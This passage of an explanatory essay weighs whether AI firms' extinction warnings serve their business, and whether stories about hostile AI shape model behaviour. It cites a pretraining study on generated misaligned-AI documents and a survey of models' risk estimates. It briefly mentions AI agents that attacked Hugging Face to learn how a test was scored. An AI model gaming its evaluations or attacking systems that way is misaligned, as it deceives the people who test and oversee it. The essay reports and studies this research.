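A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told CityNews that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and tempting to AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of what she says, since an AI company pays her.

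This charge fits Coxon poorly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up a stake that would have grown with the company's value. He also claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign. Resigning could still bring him fame or influence, but those would not benefit Anthropic.

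The AI Impacts results are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on one man's honesty. Half of the respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, though the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies. Many of these researchers benefit from public interest in AI, but they had little to gain from an anonymous survey answer.

The charge that companies want favourable rules has two versions. In the first, they want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. An audit that costs $10 million is a minor expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. In the second, they want weak rules and use their warnings to look responsible. Charlie Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying for an industry draft fits the second version better, though people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model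 is evidence against both versions, since the company lost sales and no law resulted.

AI companies may well believe the warnings and also profit from them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need everyone else to slow down first. He says they could stop on their own. The fact that they haven't is a fair reason to doubt their commitment, but not to think the danger is invented.

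### Do hostile stories make hostile machines?

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including a century of fiction about murderous robots and many essays about how an AI might deceive people. A model that learns from this text how an AI typically behaves might behave that way itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how models trained on it behave. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly by adding documents they had generated. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

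After this first stage, called pretraining, companies train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues added this kind of training, the differences between their models shrank but did not disappear.

The charge is therefore partly true, at least for small models. The most advanced systems are far larger and go through much more additional training, which may or may not weaken the effect. The generated documents were also more concentrated than anything in ordinary text, where a Terminator script is surrounded by billions of pages on other subjects. And misaligned behaviour in a test is very different from an attempt to seize power.

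Larger models clearly absorb what people write about AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on about 10%, the same as the median in the latest survey of researchers, and barely changed when the models reasoned for longer. The models probably learned this figure from human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence about the danger. Repeating an estimate is also very different from behaving like the AI in a story.

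A model could learn to behave badly without stories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was scored, and training that rewards high scores could produce this behaviour even in a model that had never been trained on science fiction. Removing the stories would leave that cause in place and deprive people of warnings they may need. Developers who worry about hostile stories can instead add examples of trustworthy AI to the training text, which doesn't require anyone else to stop writing and produced the largest improvement that Tice and colleagues reported.
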